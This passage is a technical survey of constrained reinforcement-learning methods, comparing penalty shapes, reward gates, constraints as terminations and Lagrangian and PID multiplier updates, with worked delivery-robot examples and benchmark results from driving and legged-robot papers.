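A hinge penalty has zero slope until the average cost crosses the limit, so the policy may approach the limit without slowing and overshoot it. Two algorithms from 2025 start the penalty before the limit and keep its slope finite beyond it.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the hinge in P3O with a curve that has an exponential tail. Their algorithm, IP3O, multiplies the following function of the excess v = J_C − d by a weight ρ:

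- v if v is zero or positive
- α(exp(v/α) − 1) if v is negative

Above the limit the slope is 1, as with a hinge. Below it, the slope is exp(v/α), which falls smoothly towards zero, so the policy gains a little by bringing the cost just below the limit but almost nothing by reducing it much further. The parameter α, in units of cost, sets how far below the limit the slope remains significant. With α = 0.5 and a limit of 25, the slope at a cost of 22.5 is only 0.7% of its value at the limit, so the penalty has little effect until the cost is close to the limit.

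This safety margin shifts the optimum. In the one-variable problem, x settles at 1 − α ln ρ for ρ above 1. With ρ = 2, that is 0.65 for α = 0.5 and 0.93 for α = 0.1. This example contradicts a theorem by Hazra and colleagues, which states that IP3O reaches a solution of the constrained problem whenever ρ is at least the largest multiplier. Their separate bound on the worst-case error is consistent with a shifted optimum, because it contains a term that grows with both ρ and α.

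The IP3O paper reports that the method had the fewest violations overall on two of three groups of simulated tasks, all with a limit of 25. On the third, a set of navigation tasks run with α = 0.1, the policy earned high returns but frequently exceeded the limit. In a separate test on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, α = 0.1 again gave more reward but frequent violations, and α = 0.5 met the limit best. All of these comparisons come from the paper that proposes the method. The paper also classifies IPO among the methods that penalise only after a violation, although IPO's barrier acts throughout the feasible region.

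*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead modifies the barrier so that the penalty is defined on both sides of the limit. Its algorithm, PCPO, is unrelated to the 2020 projection method with the same abbreviation. The penalty follows the ordinary logarithmic barrier until the slack falls to 1/t², where the slope is t, then continues as a straight line with that slope. In the one-variable problem with t = 10, x still settles at 0.9, and if x crosses the limit, a slope of 10 now pushes it back. Because the slope never exceeds t, the penalty fails, as a hinge would, if the task requires a multiplier larger than t.

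PCPO also adds a bonus, active only near the limit, to guide exploration there. The bound on the loss becomes m/t plus the largest possible contribution from the bonus, so increasing t alone does not make the result exact.

Yang and colleagues trained four simulated robots under speed-related cost limits, with six seeds each. They compared PCPO with four baselines, and the table shows the best of those whose average cost was within the limit. EPO is a penalty method in which a separate network sets the penalty, and TRPO is a forerunner of PPO.

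| Robot and cost limit | PCPO return | PCPO cost | Best feasible baseline | Its return | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,342 | 240 | EPO | 1,120 | 219 |
| Walker2d, 333 | 3,573 | 313 | TRPO with a Lagrangian | 2,786 | 296 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,752 | 448 | FOCOPS | 3,389 | 444 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,747 | 432 | EPO | 2,680 | 429 |

PCPO stayed within the limit on average on all four robots and had the highest return on each. These results again come from the paper that introduced the method, and the baselines include neither IPO nor P3O. The baselines also differ from PCPO in more than the penalty curve, so the table does not isolate the effect of the curve's shape. The paper also argues that PCPO must accumulate fewer violations than Lagrangian methods, but this argument compares lower bounds on each method's improvement per update, and a higher lower bound does not prove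 a better result.

### A convergence guarantee for the quadratic penalty

The guarantees above mostly concern where the optimum lies, not whether training reaches it. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) proves that a policy gradient method with a quadratic penalty reaches the optimum for one class of problems. In these problems, the agent has to explore, which is formalised as maximising the entropy of its visits to state-action pairs, while keeping a convex function of those visits below a limit. An ordinary limit on average cost is one such constraint.

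For any tolerance ε, the method produces a final policy whose expected entropy is within ε of the best feasible value and whose expected violation is at most ε. Earlier guarantees for this problem covered only averages over training, where policies below the limit can cancel out policies above it. A guarantee for the final policy is more useful because a designer deploys only one policy.

The theorem has several conditions:

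- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the policy turns smooth scores for the actions into probabilities.
- Near any setting of the parameters, different parameters produce different patterns of visits, and small changes in the pattern correspond to small changes in the parameters. Wolf and colleagues verify this for policies stored as tables, but it fails for networks with redundant parameters.
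- The objective and the constraint are smooth. Entropy itself is not smooth everywhere, so they also analyse a smoothed version.
- The duality gap is zero and a finite multiplier exists. For linear limits, one feasible policy is enough, even if it lies exactly on the limit.

The required weight grows as 1/ε, consistent with the bound of λ*/ρ on the violation. The curvature grows with the weight, so the step size must shrink in proportion to ε. The method also estimates the excess and the cost gradient from the same batch, which biases their product, and the proof controls this bias with batches that grow as 1/ε⁴. With about 1/ε² updates, the total is on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of episodes by about 64. Wolf and colleagues consider the batch size conservative in practice. The theorem covers exploration rather than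 the usual task of maximising return, but a similar result seems plausible for return, which is a simpler function of the same visits.

They compared the method with a Lagrangian-type baseline whose settings they had tuned. On a small grid world, 97% of the penalty method's policies exceeded the limit by at most 0.1, against 65% of the baseline's, over the last 1,000 rounds of training and ten seeds. With a tolerance of 0.01, the figures were 92% and 51%. On a pole-balancing task with continuous states, which the theorem does not cover, they were 97% and 70% with a tolerance of 0.1, and 94% and 53% with a tolerance of 0.01.

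On the grid world, raising the penalty weight from 0.005 to 100 reduced violations and barely changed the final entropy, but the number of rounds needed to converge rose from about 2,200 to 10,000. *CSPO* addresses step size more directly by dividing its quadratic penalty by the squared length of the cost gradient, so that each correction is meant to remove a chosen fraction of the excess, however strongly the cost responds to the parameters. This requires an accurate gradient estimate, and sparse or abrupt costs make the estimate noisy.

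## Combining objective and penalty: adding, multiplying or ending the episode

After choosing how to transform the score and what form the penalty takes, the designer has to combine them into one reward. The designer usually subtracts the penalty from the score, but can also multiply the score by a factor that shrinks as the cost rises, or end the episode when the policy breaks a limit. If the designer also exponentiates the score, the result depends on whether this is done before or after applying the penalty.

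The table applies five combinations to the delivery robot. The last row uses a hard gate, a factor that is 1 if the episode's cost is at most 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Careful | Brisk | Reckless | Brisk is best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score − λ × cost, λ = 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | λ from 2.5 to 5 |
| exp(score) − λ × cost, λ = 4 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 50.6 | No λ |
| exp(score − λ × cost), λ = 4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1 | λ from 2.5 to 5 |
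| score × exp(−k × cost), k = 2 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.54 | k from 0.87 to 3.47 |
| score × hard gate | 1 | 2 | 0 | No weight needed |

### Exponentiating before or after the penalty

With exp(score) − λ × cost, reckless driving is best for any λ below 51.9, and careful driving for any λ above it. The exponential turns the scores of 1, 2 and 4 into 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6. Going from careful to brisk driving now adds 23 points per unit of cost, and going from brisk to reckless adds 59. Without the exponential, these ratios were 5 and 2.5. Because the second ratio is now larger, brisk driving lies below the straight line between the other two on a plot of exp(score) against cost, so no λ makes it the best choice.

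Adjusting λ during training doesn't solve this. Suppose a method holds the expected cost at exactly 0.2. The best policy under the exponentiated objective then drives carefully 80% of the time and recklessly 20% of the time, for an average exponentiated score of 13.1. Always driving briskly has the same expected cost and a higher raw score (2 rather than 1.6), but its exponentiated score is only 7.4. Training would therefore meet the cost limit but produce the policy with the lower raw score.

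With a milder exponential, exp(β × score), brisk driving is best for some λ as long as β is below about 0.45. The range of λ can be narrow, and at β = 0.4 it is only 3.41 to 3.67. Taking a logarithm after averaging, as the entropic objective does, is not enough to make brisk driving best. At β = 1 and λ = 4, log E[exp(score)] − λ × E[cost] is 1.2 for always driving briskly and 1.77 for the mixture of careful and reckless driving.

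If the designer subtracts the penalty before applying the exponential, guaranteed outcomes keep their order for every λ, although the exponential still overvalues gambles. It also turns a penalised score of −5 into 0.007 and one of −50 into practically zero, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer the milder of two severe violations. Subtracting first is still safer for a designer who needs the exponential, provided something other than the reward rules out severe violations.

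### Multiplying by a soft factor

Since exp(score − λ × cost) equals exp(score) × exp(−λ × cost), exponentiating a penalised score is already a form of multiplication. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, keep the exponential for the penalties but not for the task. They trained a four-legged robot to follow speed commands in many different gaits, with the reward

r_pos × exp(c × r_neg)

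The combined reward is r_pos · exp(c · r_neg), where r_pos is the sum of the positive terms for following the commands, r_neg is the sum of the negative terms for faults such as slipping feet and jerky actions, and c is 0.02. This product can never be negative, which addresses the concern that the robot might abandon the task or end the episode early if the penalties outweighed the task reward. Penalties that total −10 reduce the task reward by 18%, and penalties of −100 reduce it by 86%.

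The reward a robot loses for a fault is therefore proportional to its task reward. If penalties total −10, a robot with a task reward of 1 loses 0.18, while one with a task reward of 0.1 loses 0.018. Early in training, when the robot can hardly walk, the penalties barely affect what it learns, and their influence grows as it improves. The drawback is that a robot failing at the task has little incentive to avoid damaging itself.

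Multiplying by a penalty factor also changes which adjustments to the score are harmless. In the delivery example, multiplying every score by 20 does not change the range of k that selects brisk driving, whereas a subtracted penalty would need a λ 20 times as large. Adding 10 to every score makes no difference with a subtracted penalty, but with a product it moves the range of k to between 0.19 and 0.44. If a score is negative, the factor rewards the violation, since multiplying by 0.5 turns −2 into −1.

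A soft factor has the same difficulty with an average limit of 0.1 as a linear penalty does. Each way of driving has a fixed reward, so a mixture of careful and brisk driving can match the better of the two but never exceed it.

### Hard gates

A hard gate needs no weight, and it matches the many benchmarks that score a system zero for any serious error. But it applies to each episode separately. With a threshold of 0.1, brisk driving always gets zero reward, even though a limit of 0.1 on the average across episodes would allow the robot to drive briskly half the time.

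When outcomes are uncertain, a gate doesn't impose an absolute limit either. The expected reward is the probability of passing the gate multiplied by the average score of the episodes that pass. A driving style that passes 90% of the time and averages 0.95 when it passes has an expected reward of 0.855, which beats a style that always passes and scores 0.80. In general, a violation probability of p gives a higher expected reward than always passing if it raises the average score of passing episodes by a factor of more than 1/(1 − p). For a 1% risk of collision, the score only has to rise by slightly more than 1%.

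The more immediate problem for training is that every violation gets the same reward, zero. A car that clips the kerb gets the same reward as one that drives into a wall, and if a planned route breaks two rules, correcting one of them doesn't raise the reward. Under GRPO, a group in which every answer fails the gate provides no learning signal. If 5% of the answers to a prompt pass, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one passing answer, but this falls to 15% if only 1% pass.

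### Gates and limits on a driving benchmark

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses the driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2 to compare a gated reward with separate limits. A three-billion-parameter vision-language model first learned from recorded driving, then trained with reinforcement learning for two passes through about 11,000 further scenes, with groups of 16 answers. In each scene, the model proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator scores it.

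The benchmark's score multiplies four hard gates by a weighted average. The gates check that the car causes no collision, stays on the drivable area, drives in the correct direction and obeys traffic lights. The average covers progress, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping. Some runs used this score directly as the reward. Others maximised only the weighted average and turned the first three gates into limits, each with its own multiplier and a target of 99% compliance. The traffic-light gate did not need a limit because the model almost always obeyed traffic lights.

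The benchmark has two stages. The first uses real scenes, and the second uses synthetic scenes in which the car starts in a poor position or at a poor angle and has to correct it. The last three columns are for the first stage.

| Training | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
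| GRPO, gated score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| PPO, gated score | 0.589 | 0.415 | 0.944 | 0.731 | 0.862 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 |
| GRPO with separate limits | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

Training on the gated score lowered that score with both algorithms and in both stages. Both methods with separate limits improved on the starting model. GRPO with limits did best on the real scenes and the Lagrangian version of PPO did best on the synthetic ones, although neither reached 99% drivable-area compliance. GRPO with limits also standardises the reward and each cost separately. Without that step, it still scored 0.743 on the real scenes, but it scored 0.436 on the synthetic ones, slightly below the starting model.

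The paper attributes the gated reward's failure to a collapse of the learning signal, since any violation wipes out the information in the other terms. This is probably part of the explanation, but on the real test scenes the starting model passes each gate at least 79% of the time, so groups with no passing answer should be common only in difficult scenes. The model trained with GRPO also did learn something, since the table shows that it made more progress and caused more collisions. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16 in the average, so its rise from 0.836 to 0.944 adds only about 0.03, too little to make up for the extra violations even under the gated score. This exchange may have scored better on the training scenes than on the harder test scenes.

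The experiment also does not show that adding is better than multiplying. Four versions of GRPO that used a fixed weighted sum of the gates and the average scored between 0.445 and 0.623 on the real scenes. Only one beat the gated reward, and none beat the starting model. The improvement came with limits whose multipliers adapted during training.

*NoRD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a gated driving score can work well as a reward, but that this can depend on the algorithm. The starting model scored 76.7 out of 100. GRPO raised this to only 77.2, while Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, raised it to 85.6. The paper also cites an earlier system that gained 9% with ordinary GRPO after training on more data.

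Dividing by the standard deviation matters because gates produce widely spread rewards. If half the answers in a group crash and earn 0 while the rest earn 0.9, the division gives them the same advantages as in a group where half earn 0.90 and half earn 0.92, so avoiding a crash counts for no more than a slight gain in comfort. Without the division, the advantages in the first group are 45 times as large. Rawal and colleagues' variant also changed the clipping and dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so removing the division may not account for the whole difference. Gated rewards remain in use. *FocusDrive* (2026), for example, trains with GRPO directly on a gated score.

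### Keeping some signal behind the gate

A designer can keep a gate and still give the policy something to learn from when it fails. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, do this by rewarding each step of a drive separately:

reward = route completed in this step × soft factors − T

The soft factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward when the car commits faults such as speeding. A collision or another major fault ends the episode. T also subtracts 1 point for collisions and running red lights, which is small compared with the 100 points for a whole route. A car that crashes after 60% of the route therefore keeps nearly all the reward it has earned, so the policy can learn that crashing later is better than crashing early. Under the NAVSIM gate, by contrast, one violation cancels the whole reward.

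Jaeger and colleagues add that a factor must stay above zero if it penalizes a fault the policy can't avoid early in training, such as jerky driving. Otherwise, the agent would receive no reward. They also say T must be small enough that the agent isn't punished for starting to drive.

They compared this reward with an older one that adds separate terms for speed, position and orientation. The table shows the driving score in the CARLA simulator, averaged over five training seeds, for two mini-batch sizes (the number of samples in each gradient step).

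| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion with factors | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, training on the sum produced a policy that stood still on many routes, because a stationary car still earned good rewards for position and orientation. Some policies trained on the sum also learned to wait at green lights, because a car standing at a red light earned the full speed reward. Multiplying by route completion removes both incentives, because a car that doesn't move earns nothing. But the product did worse with the smaller mini-batch, so it needs more data per update. With a mini-batch of 16,384 and 300 million samples, Jaeger and colleagues raised the driving score to 64.

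Another remedy is a small reward outside the gate. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about driving using software tools. Its reward includes a small bonus for incorrect answers with at least one valid tool call, because a reward for correctness alone gives no gradient on questions that the model cannot yet answer. As a side effect, an incorrect answer with a valid tool call earns more than a correct answer without one. Designers who add such a bonus should check how it changes the ranking of complete answers.

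The gate can also be softer. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *AP-GRPO*, train a model to reconstruct what people with speech disorders meant to say. Their gate measures how many of the clearly audible words an answer preserves, and a small constant keeps it above zero. They add the gate's logarithm to the rest of the reward, which turns the product into a sum. If the constant is 0.01, preserving half the words lowers the reward by 0.68 and preserving none lowers it by 4.6, so partial improvements still raise the reward. A separate constraint with an adaptive multiplier requires the gate to average at least 0.95.

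### Constraints as Terminations

If a violation ends the episode, the agent loses all future rewards. This is a strong penalty when the expected future rewards are large, and it needs no penalty weight. In a task with many limits, however, an untrained policy may break one at every step and never collect any reward.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replace the certain ending with a probability. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, computes a termination probability δ at each step:

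δ = max over limits i of [ p_i × min(1, excess_i / largest recent excess_i) ]

The excess is the amount by which the robot breaks a limit, and p_i is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that limit. The largest recent excess is a moving average of the worst violation in each batch, so as the policy improves, a violation of a given size leads to a higher δ. The simulated robot carries on after a violation. Only the training calculation changes, by scaling down the current reward r and the value V of the next state:

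value of the step = (1 − δ) × (r + γV)

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, for a discounted total of 100. A single step with δ = 0.25 removes a quarter of the reward from that step on. If δ is 0.05 at every step, the robot collects only 16, and if it is 0.25 at every step, 2.9. Small probabilities therefore strongly discourage persistent violations but still leave room for an occasional one.

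Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_i to 1 for hard limits, such as collisions of the robot's body or knees. For soft limits, such as joint torque, they raise it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot can explore freely at first. *SoloParkour* (2024) keeps this schedule and takes the square root of each excess to make the method less sensitive to extreme values. A violation at 1% of the recent maximum then counts as 10%.

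Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on the four-legged robot Solo-12 with more than 60 limits. In simulation on flat ground, over four seeds, it earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their adaptation of P3O, the hinge-penalty method, earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Ending the future rewards on any violation earned 0, as did treating every limit as hard, because the robot always broke some limit at the start of training and so had nothing to learn from.

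On a real obstacle course, the robot succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Turning the walking task itself into a limit as well raised success to 91% and torque violations to 1.7%. Keeping the limits on walking style active on every obstacle cut success to 34%, because the robot must tilt its body to climb a platform, for example. A badly chosen limit can therefore do more harm than a poor method of combining it with the reward.

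### What termination leaves unenforced

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, applied the method to a simulated four-legged robot with an arm that has to reach targets under lunar gravity. They point out that a soft limit is a strong preference and does not guarantee compliance. The agent will keep breaking it if the extra reward exceeds the expected loss from termination. Because δ depends only on the worst violation at each step, reducing a smaller violation in the same step earns nothing. The formula also has no cost limit d, so the designer has to tune p_i and measure the resulting violations.

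In tests with 5,000 simulated robots, the policy never broke a hard limit. The next table gives the share of time it exceeded each of three soft limits, compared with a policy trained only on the hard limits.

| Soft limit | With soft limits | Without soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.9% |
| Distance of leg joints from their normal position | 6.5% | 38.6% |
| Body speed | 11.6% | 22.7% |

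The speed limit of 0.25 m/s allowed the robot to travel at most 2.5 metres in a 10-second episode, and the most distant targets were 2.5 metres away. The robot could not reach those targets in time without exceeding the limit, so the task conflicted with the limit.

The lunar study also identifies a problem with penalties in the reward. The factor 1 − δ shrinks the whole reward at that step, including any penalties. If the task reward is 1 and the penalty for power use is 3, the net reward is −2, and a violation with δ = 0.5 raises it to −1. The power penalty tends to be reduced when it is large, because breaking a torque limit usually also means using a lot of power.

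Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore make every reward term non-negative. For power use ψ, they replace the penalty −ψ with the reward exp(−ψ/μ), where μ sets the scale, so low power use earns a reward close to 1. A violation can then only reduce the return. Chane-Sane and colleagues already assumed non-negative rewards but did not discuss how ordinary penalties interact with termination.

A violation lowers the value of a step by δ × (r + γV), so the agent gains from it only if r + γV is negative. With r = −2 and a discounted future value of 50, a violation with δ = 0.5 still lowers the value by 24, even though it halves the penalty. Replacing the power penalty with a non-negative exponential also doesn't restore the full incentive to save power. At δ = 1 the reward for low power use vanishes with all the other rewards, and at very high power use the exponential is almost flat. The lunar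 study supports its rule with this kind of argument and did not train a policy with ordinary penalties for comparison. Non-negative terms are still a sensible default with this method, because they guarantee that the agent never gains from termination.

### Leaving early to escape penalties

Negative rewards give an agent an incentive to end the episode early whenever it can, with or without Constraints as Terminations. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and each step earns −1. With γ = 0.99, the return for staying to the end is about −63. If the agent can end the episode by falling over, at a penalty of 10, it gets a higher return by falling over at once. To remove this incentive, the penalty would have to exceed about 63 at the first step and about 39 halfway through.

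*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) traces the problem to the reward of zero that algorithms implicitly assign after an episode ends. In imitation learning, the setting the paper studies, an algorithm infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and some common formulas for that reward produce only positive or only negative values. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes termination bias, the tendency to end an episode to stop negative rewards, from survival bias, the tendency to prolong it to collect positive ones.

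These biases can make a faulty algorithm look good. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests in which an agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Each step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always ends the episode early does well on the −1 test and badly on the +1 test, so it takes both tests to reveal the bias.

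Before training, a designer can check whether the reward favors ending the episode early by comparing the discounted return of a mediocre but complete episode with the return from quitting at the first step. If quitting has the higher return, the designer can reduce the other penalties, raise the task reward or increase the penalty for quitting. Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step also works, but only for tasks without a goal to reach, such as walking.

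### Putting penalties off

Even if the agent can't end the episode early, discounting gives it a reason to delay. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) gave a four-legged robot six seconds to reach a target up to five metres away. The task reward came only in the last second, while penalties for torque, collisions and abrupt movements applied throughout and were larger when the robot walked. The robot learned to wait, then run to the target at the last moment.

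A simple model shows why. Suppose a robot must cover a fixed distance in 100 steps and receives a penalty equal to the square of its speed at each step. A constant speed minimizes the total penalty without discounting, but with a discount factor γ, the robot minimizes the discounted total by multiplying its speed by 1/γ at every step. Its final speed is then 2.7 times its initial speed for γ = 0.99, and about 160 times for γ = 0.95.

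To discourage waiting, Rudin and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for each step in which the robot moved slower than 0.1 m/s while more than half a metre from the target. A discount factor closer to 1 also weakens the incentive to wait, but they note that it must stay below 1 for PPO to be stable.

Discounting can hide violations of a limit in the same way. At γ = 0.99, a unit of cost at step 500 adds only 0.007 to the discounted total, so a policy can meet a limit on discounted cost by postponing its violations. Ending the episode also penalizes late violations less when the task has a fixed length. An agent that earns 1 per step for 100 steps loses 90 if a violation ends the episode after step 10, but only 5 if it does so after step 95. If late violations matter as much as early ones, the designer should limit the undiscounted cost or add a separate penalty for violations near the end.

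## Setting the penalty weight: fixed, adaptive and controlled

Even with the right penalty weight, a policy can miss the cost limit if the weight stays fixed, so Lagrangian methods adjust the weight while the policy learns. This creates a feedback loop in which the weight changes the policy, the policy changes the cost, and the cost changes the weight. The loop can oscillate, and much of the research on Lagrangian methods is about damping these oscillations.

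### The multiplier update

One round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the costs to estimate J_C, and subtract the limit to get the excess, J_C − d.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η × excess), where η is the multiplier's step size.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, using reward − λ × cost.

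The third step moves λ towards the value that minimises D(λ). When the duality gap is zero, the minimum of D(λ) equals the best feasible return.

In the delivery example with d = 0.1, suppose the policy trains to completion in every round, so the robot always takes the best action for the current λ. With η = 1 and a starting value of 4.05, training goes as follows:

| Round | λ | Best action | Cost | Change in λ |
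|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.05 | Brisk | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 4.15 | Brisk | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| … | … | Brisk | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 10 | 4.95 | Brisk | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| 11 | 5.05 | Careful | 0 | −0.1 |
| 12 | 4.95 | Brisk | 0.2 | +0.1 |

From round 10 onwards, λ alternates between 4.95 and 5.05, while the robot alternates between brisk driving, which incurs twice the cost limit, and careful driving, which incurs no cost. The solution is an equal mix of the two, with a score of 1.5 and a cost of 0.1. No single round produces this mix, but the average over many rounds approaches the same score and cost.

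The average approaches the limit because λ accumulates the excess from each round. While λ stays above zero, each round's excess equals the change in λ divided by η, so the average excess over K rounds is (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). This shrinks towards zero if λ stays bounded. In the example, it is 0.01 after 100 rounds. If λ hits zero along the way, the average excess is at most the value this formula gives.

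None of this guarantees anything about a single policy. Deploying the last policy gives either 0 or 0.2. To reproduce the average, a designer could save the policies from many rounds and pick one at random before each episode.

### Cycles when the policy learns gradually

Real policies change a little with each update instead of jumping to the best action. Suppose the robot has already stopped driving recklessly and drives briskly with probability p. If the policy's learning rate is 1, each update changes p by about −0.4p²(1 − p)²(λ − 5) and changes λ by 0.2η(p − 0.5). So p falls whenever λ is above 5, and λ rises whenever p is above one half. For small steps, these two rules keep the following quantity constant:

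1/(2p(1 − p)) + (λ − 5)²/η

Training therefore follows a closed loop and never converges. The table shows the loops that start from p = 0.5 and λ = 4.

| Step size η | Range of the cost | Range of λ | Updates per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 to 0.191 | 4 to 6 | About 500 |
| 1 | 0.042 to 0.158 | 4 to 6 | About 100 |
| 10 | 0.078 to 0.122 | 4 to 6 | About 28 |

In all three cases the average cost over a cycle is 0.1, and the policy exceeds the limit half the time. A larger η narrows the range of costs because λ responds before the policy has changed much. It also makes λ jump with every random error in the measured cost, but this calculation leaves out those errors.

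The overshoot comes from the running total. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. λ therefore peaks at 6 when the cost gets back to the limit. It then starts to drop, but the cost keeps falling until λ reaches 5.

### From slow multipliers to PID control

An early method, RCPO (Tessler et al., 2018), updates the multiplier λ much more slowly than the policy, which in turn learns more slowly than the critic. Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a feasible policy if the step sizes shrink at suitable rates and every local minimum of the training penalty is a policy that meets the limit. With a limit on motor torque, for example, a policy that applies no torque is feasible, so the second condition holds if gradient steps can reach that policy from anywhere. The theorem does not guarantee convergence to the best feasible policy.

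RCPO also trains the policy on a discounted penalty but updates λ from the actual constraint, measured over whole episodes. The critic needs a discounted sum of costs, while the designer may want to limit something else, such as the average torque or the probability of a crash. In a grid world where a rover had to reach a goal without hitting rocks, this approach learned faster and with less variation than optimising the constraint directly, both when the probability of failure was limited to 1% and when it was limited to 50%.

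RCPO finished below the 25% torque limit on three of the six robots, including Ant at 15.2%, and above it on the other three by at most 1.7 percentage points. Tessler and colleagues started λ at zero and used an initial step size of 0.0000005, which they reduced over time to avoid oscillation.

They also point out a weakness of fixed weights unrelated to ties. Returns are low at the start of training and grow as the policy improves, so a weight that suits the final policy may dominate the reward early on. The agent may then settle on a policy that satisfies the constraint but ignores the task.

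Control engineering offers another way to deal with the cycles. The multiplier update is an integral controller, because λ is proportional to the accumulated excess. A quadratic penalty is a proportional controller, because its effective λ depends on the current excess. A proportional controller reacts immediately but needs a lasting excess to keep λ above zero, so the quadratic penalty always settled above the limit. An integral controller can hold λ at any value with no excess, but it reacts late.

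Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel combined the two in 2020, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, and added a third term for the trend:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The derivative term is zero when the cost is falling, so it resists increases in cost but not decreases. In experiments, this rule made training more stable than the integral term alone.

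If the integral term in the delivery example stays at 1 and K_P is set to 10, an excess of 0.1 immediately adds 1 to λ. With this damping, small swings around the solution shrink by about 90% in each cycle instead of continuing forever.

Delay has the opposite effect. If the measured cost is ten updates old, perhaps because the code averages it over past episodes, small oscillations grow about sevenfold per cycle with the integral term alone. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 10 reduces the growth to about 1.6-fold, which is still unstable. A designer should therefore estimate the cost from recent episodes before tuning the gains.

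### A comparison over 2,480 runs

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) tests how well these updates work in practice on eight tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In four, a simple robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four, a simulated walking or running robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit.

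They first measured the trade-off. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, using ten random seeds per weight. This took 2,000 runs of 35 million steps each. The other 480 runs compared three ways of setting the weight at two cost limits per task, again with ten seeds: a fixed weight, chosen where the measured cost curve crossed the limit; the standard multiplier update; and PID control.

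The trade-off curves had very different shapes. On PointCircle, where a robot has to circle inside a boundary, tightening the cost limit reduced return a lot when the limit was below about 20 and very little when it was above that. On PointButton, the slope was roughly constant. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, then steep again. If the agent can randomise between policies, the true frontier cannot have this shape, so the Hopper curve must partly reflect imperfect training or the smoothing of noisy results.

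The table summarises the 16 combinations of task and limit, using average return and cost over the last 5% of training.

| Method | Average cost within the limit | Highest return among methods within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Standard multiplier update | 12 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| PID control | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

No method was best throughout, and the best method for a task often changed with the limit. On PointPush, for example, only the standard update met a limit of 10, and only PID control met a limit of 25. On PointGoal, no method met a limit of 25.

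The standard update sometimes exceeded the cost limit, but only slightly. Its largest excess was on Ant, where the cost was 27.8 and the limit was 25, while PID control reached a cost of 27.5 on PointGoal, where the limit was 10.

The fixed weights gave erratic results even though choosing them took 250 runs per task. On PointCircle, the weight chosen for a cost limit of 25 gave a cost of only 4.75, but its return of 45.2 was still close to the 46.1 that PID control reached at a cost of 23.4. On Ant, the weight chosen for the same limit gave a cost of 0.5 and an average return of −2,602, while the adaptive methods had returns above 3,300. Spoor and colleagues attribute such errors to smoothing in the estimated curves. They also found that results varied a lot between seeds. On HalfCheetah, the fixed weight for a limit of 400 gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so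 many runs can exceed the limit even when the average is below it.

Training itself also appears to have failed sometimes. Any policy that meets a limit of 25 also meets a limit of 400, so loosening the limit should never reduce the best achievable return. Yet on Ant, the standard update reached a return of 3,387 with the limit at 25 and 2,727 with it at 400.

The study is weaker evidence about PID control. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, and they acknowledge this limitation. By their formulas, an excess of 10 lasting 100 updates raises the accumulated part of λ by 0.1 with this setting, but by 35 with the standard update, whose step size was 0.035. The proportional term adds only 0.001. The experiment therefore compares a fast multiplier with a slow one and hardly tests the damping that PID control is meant to provide.

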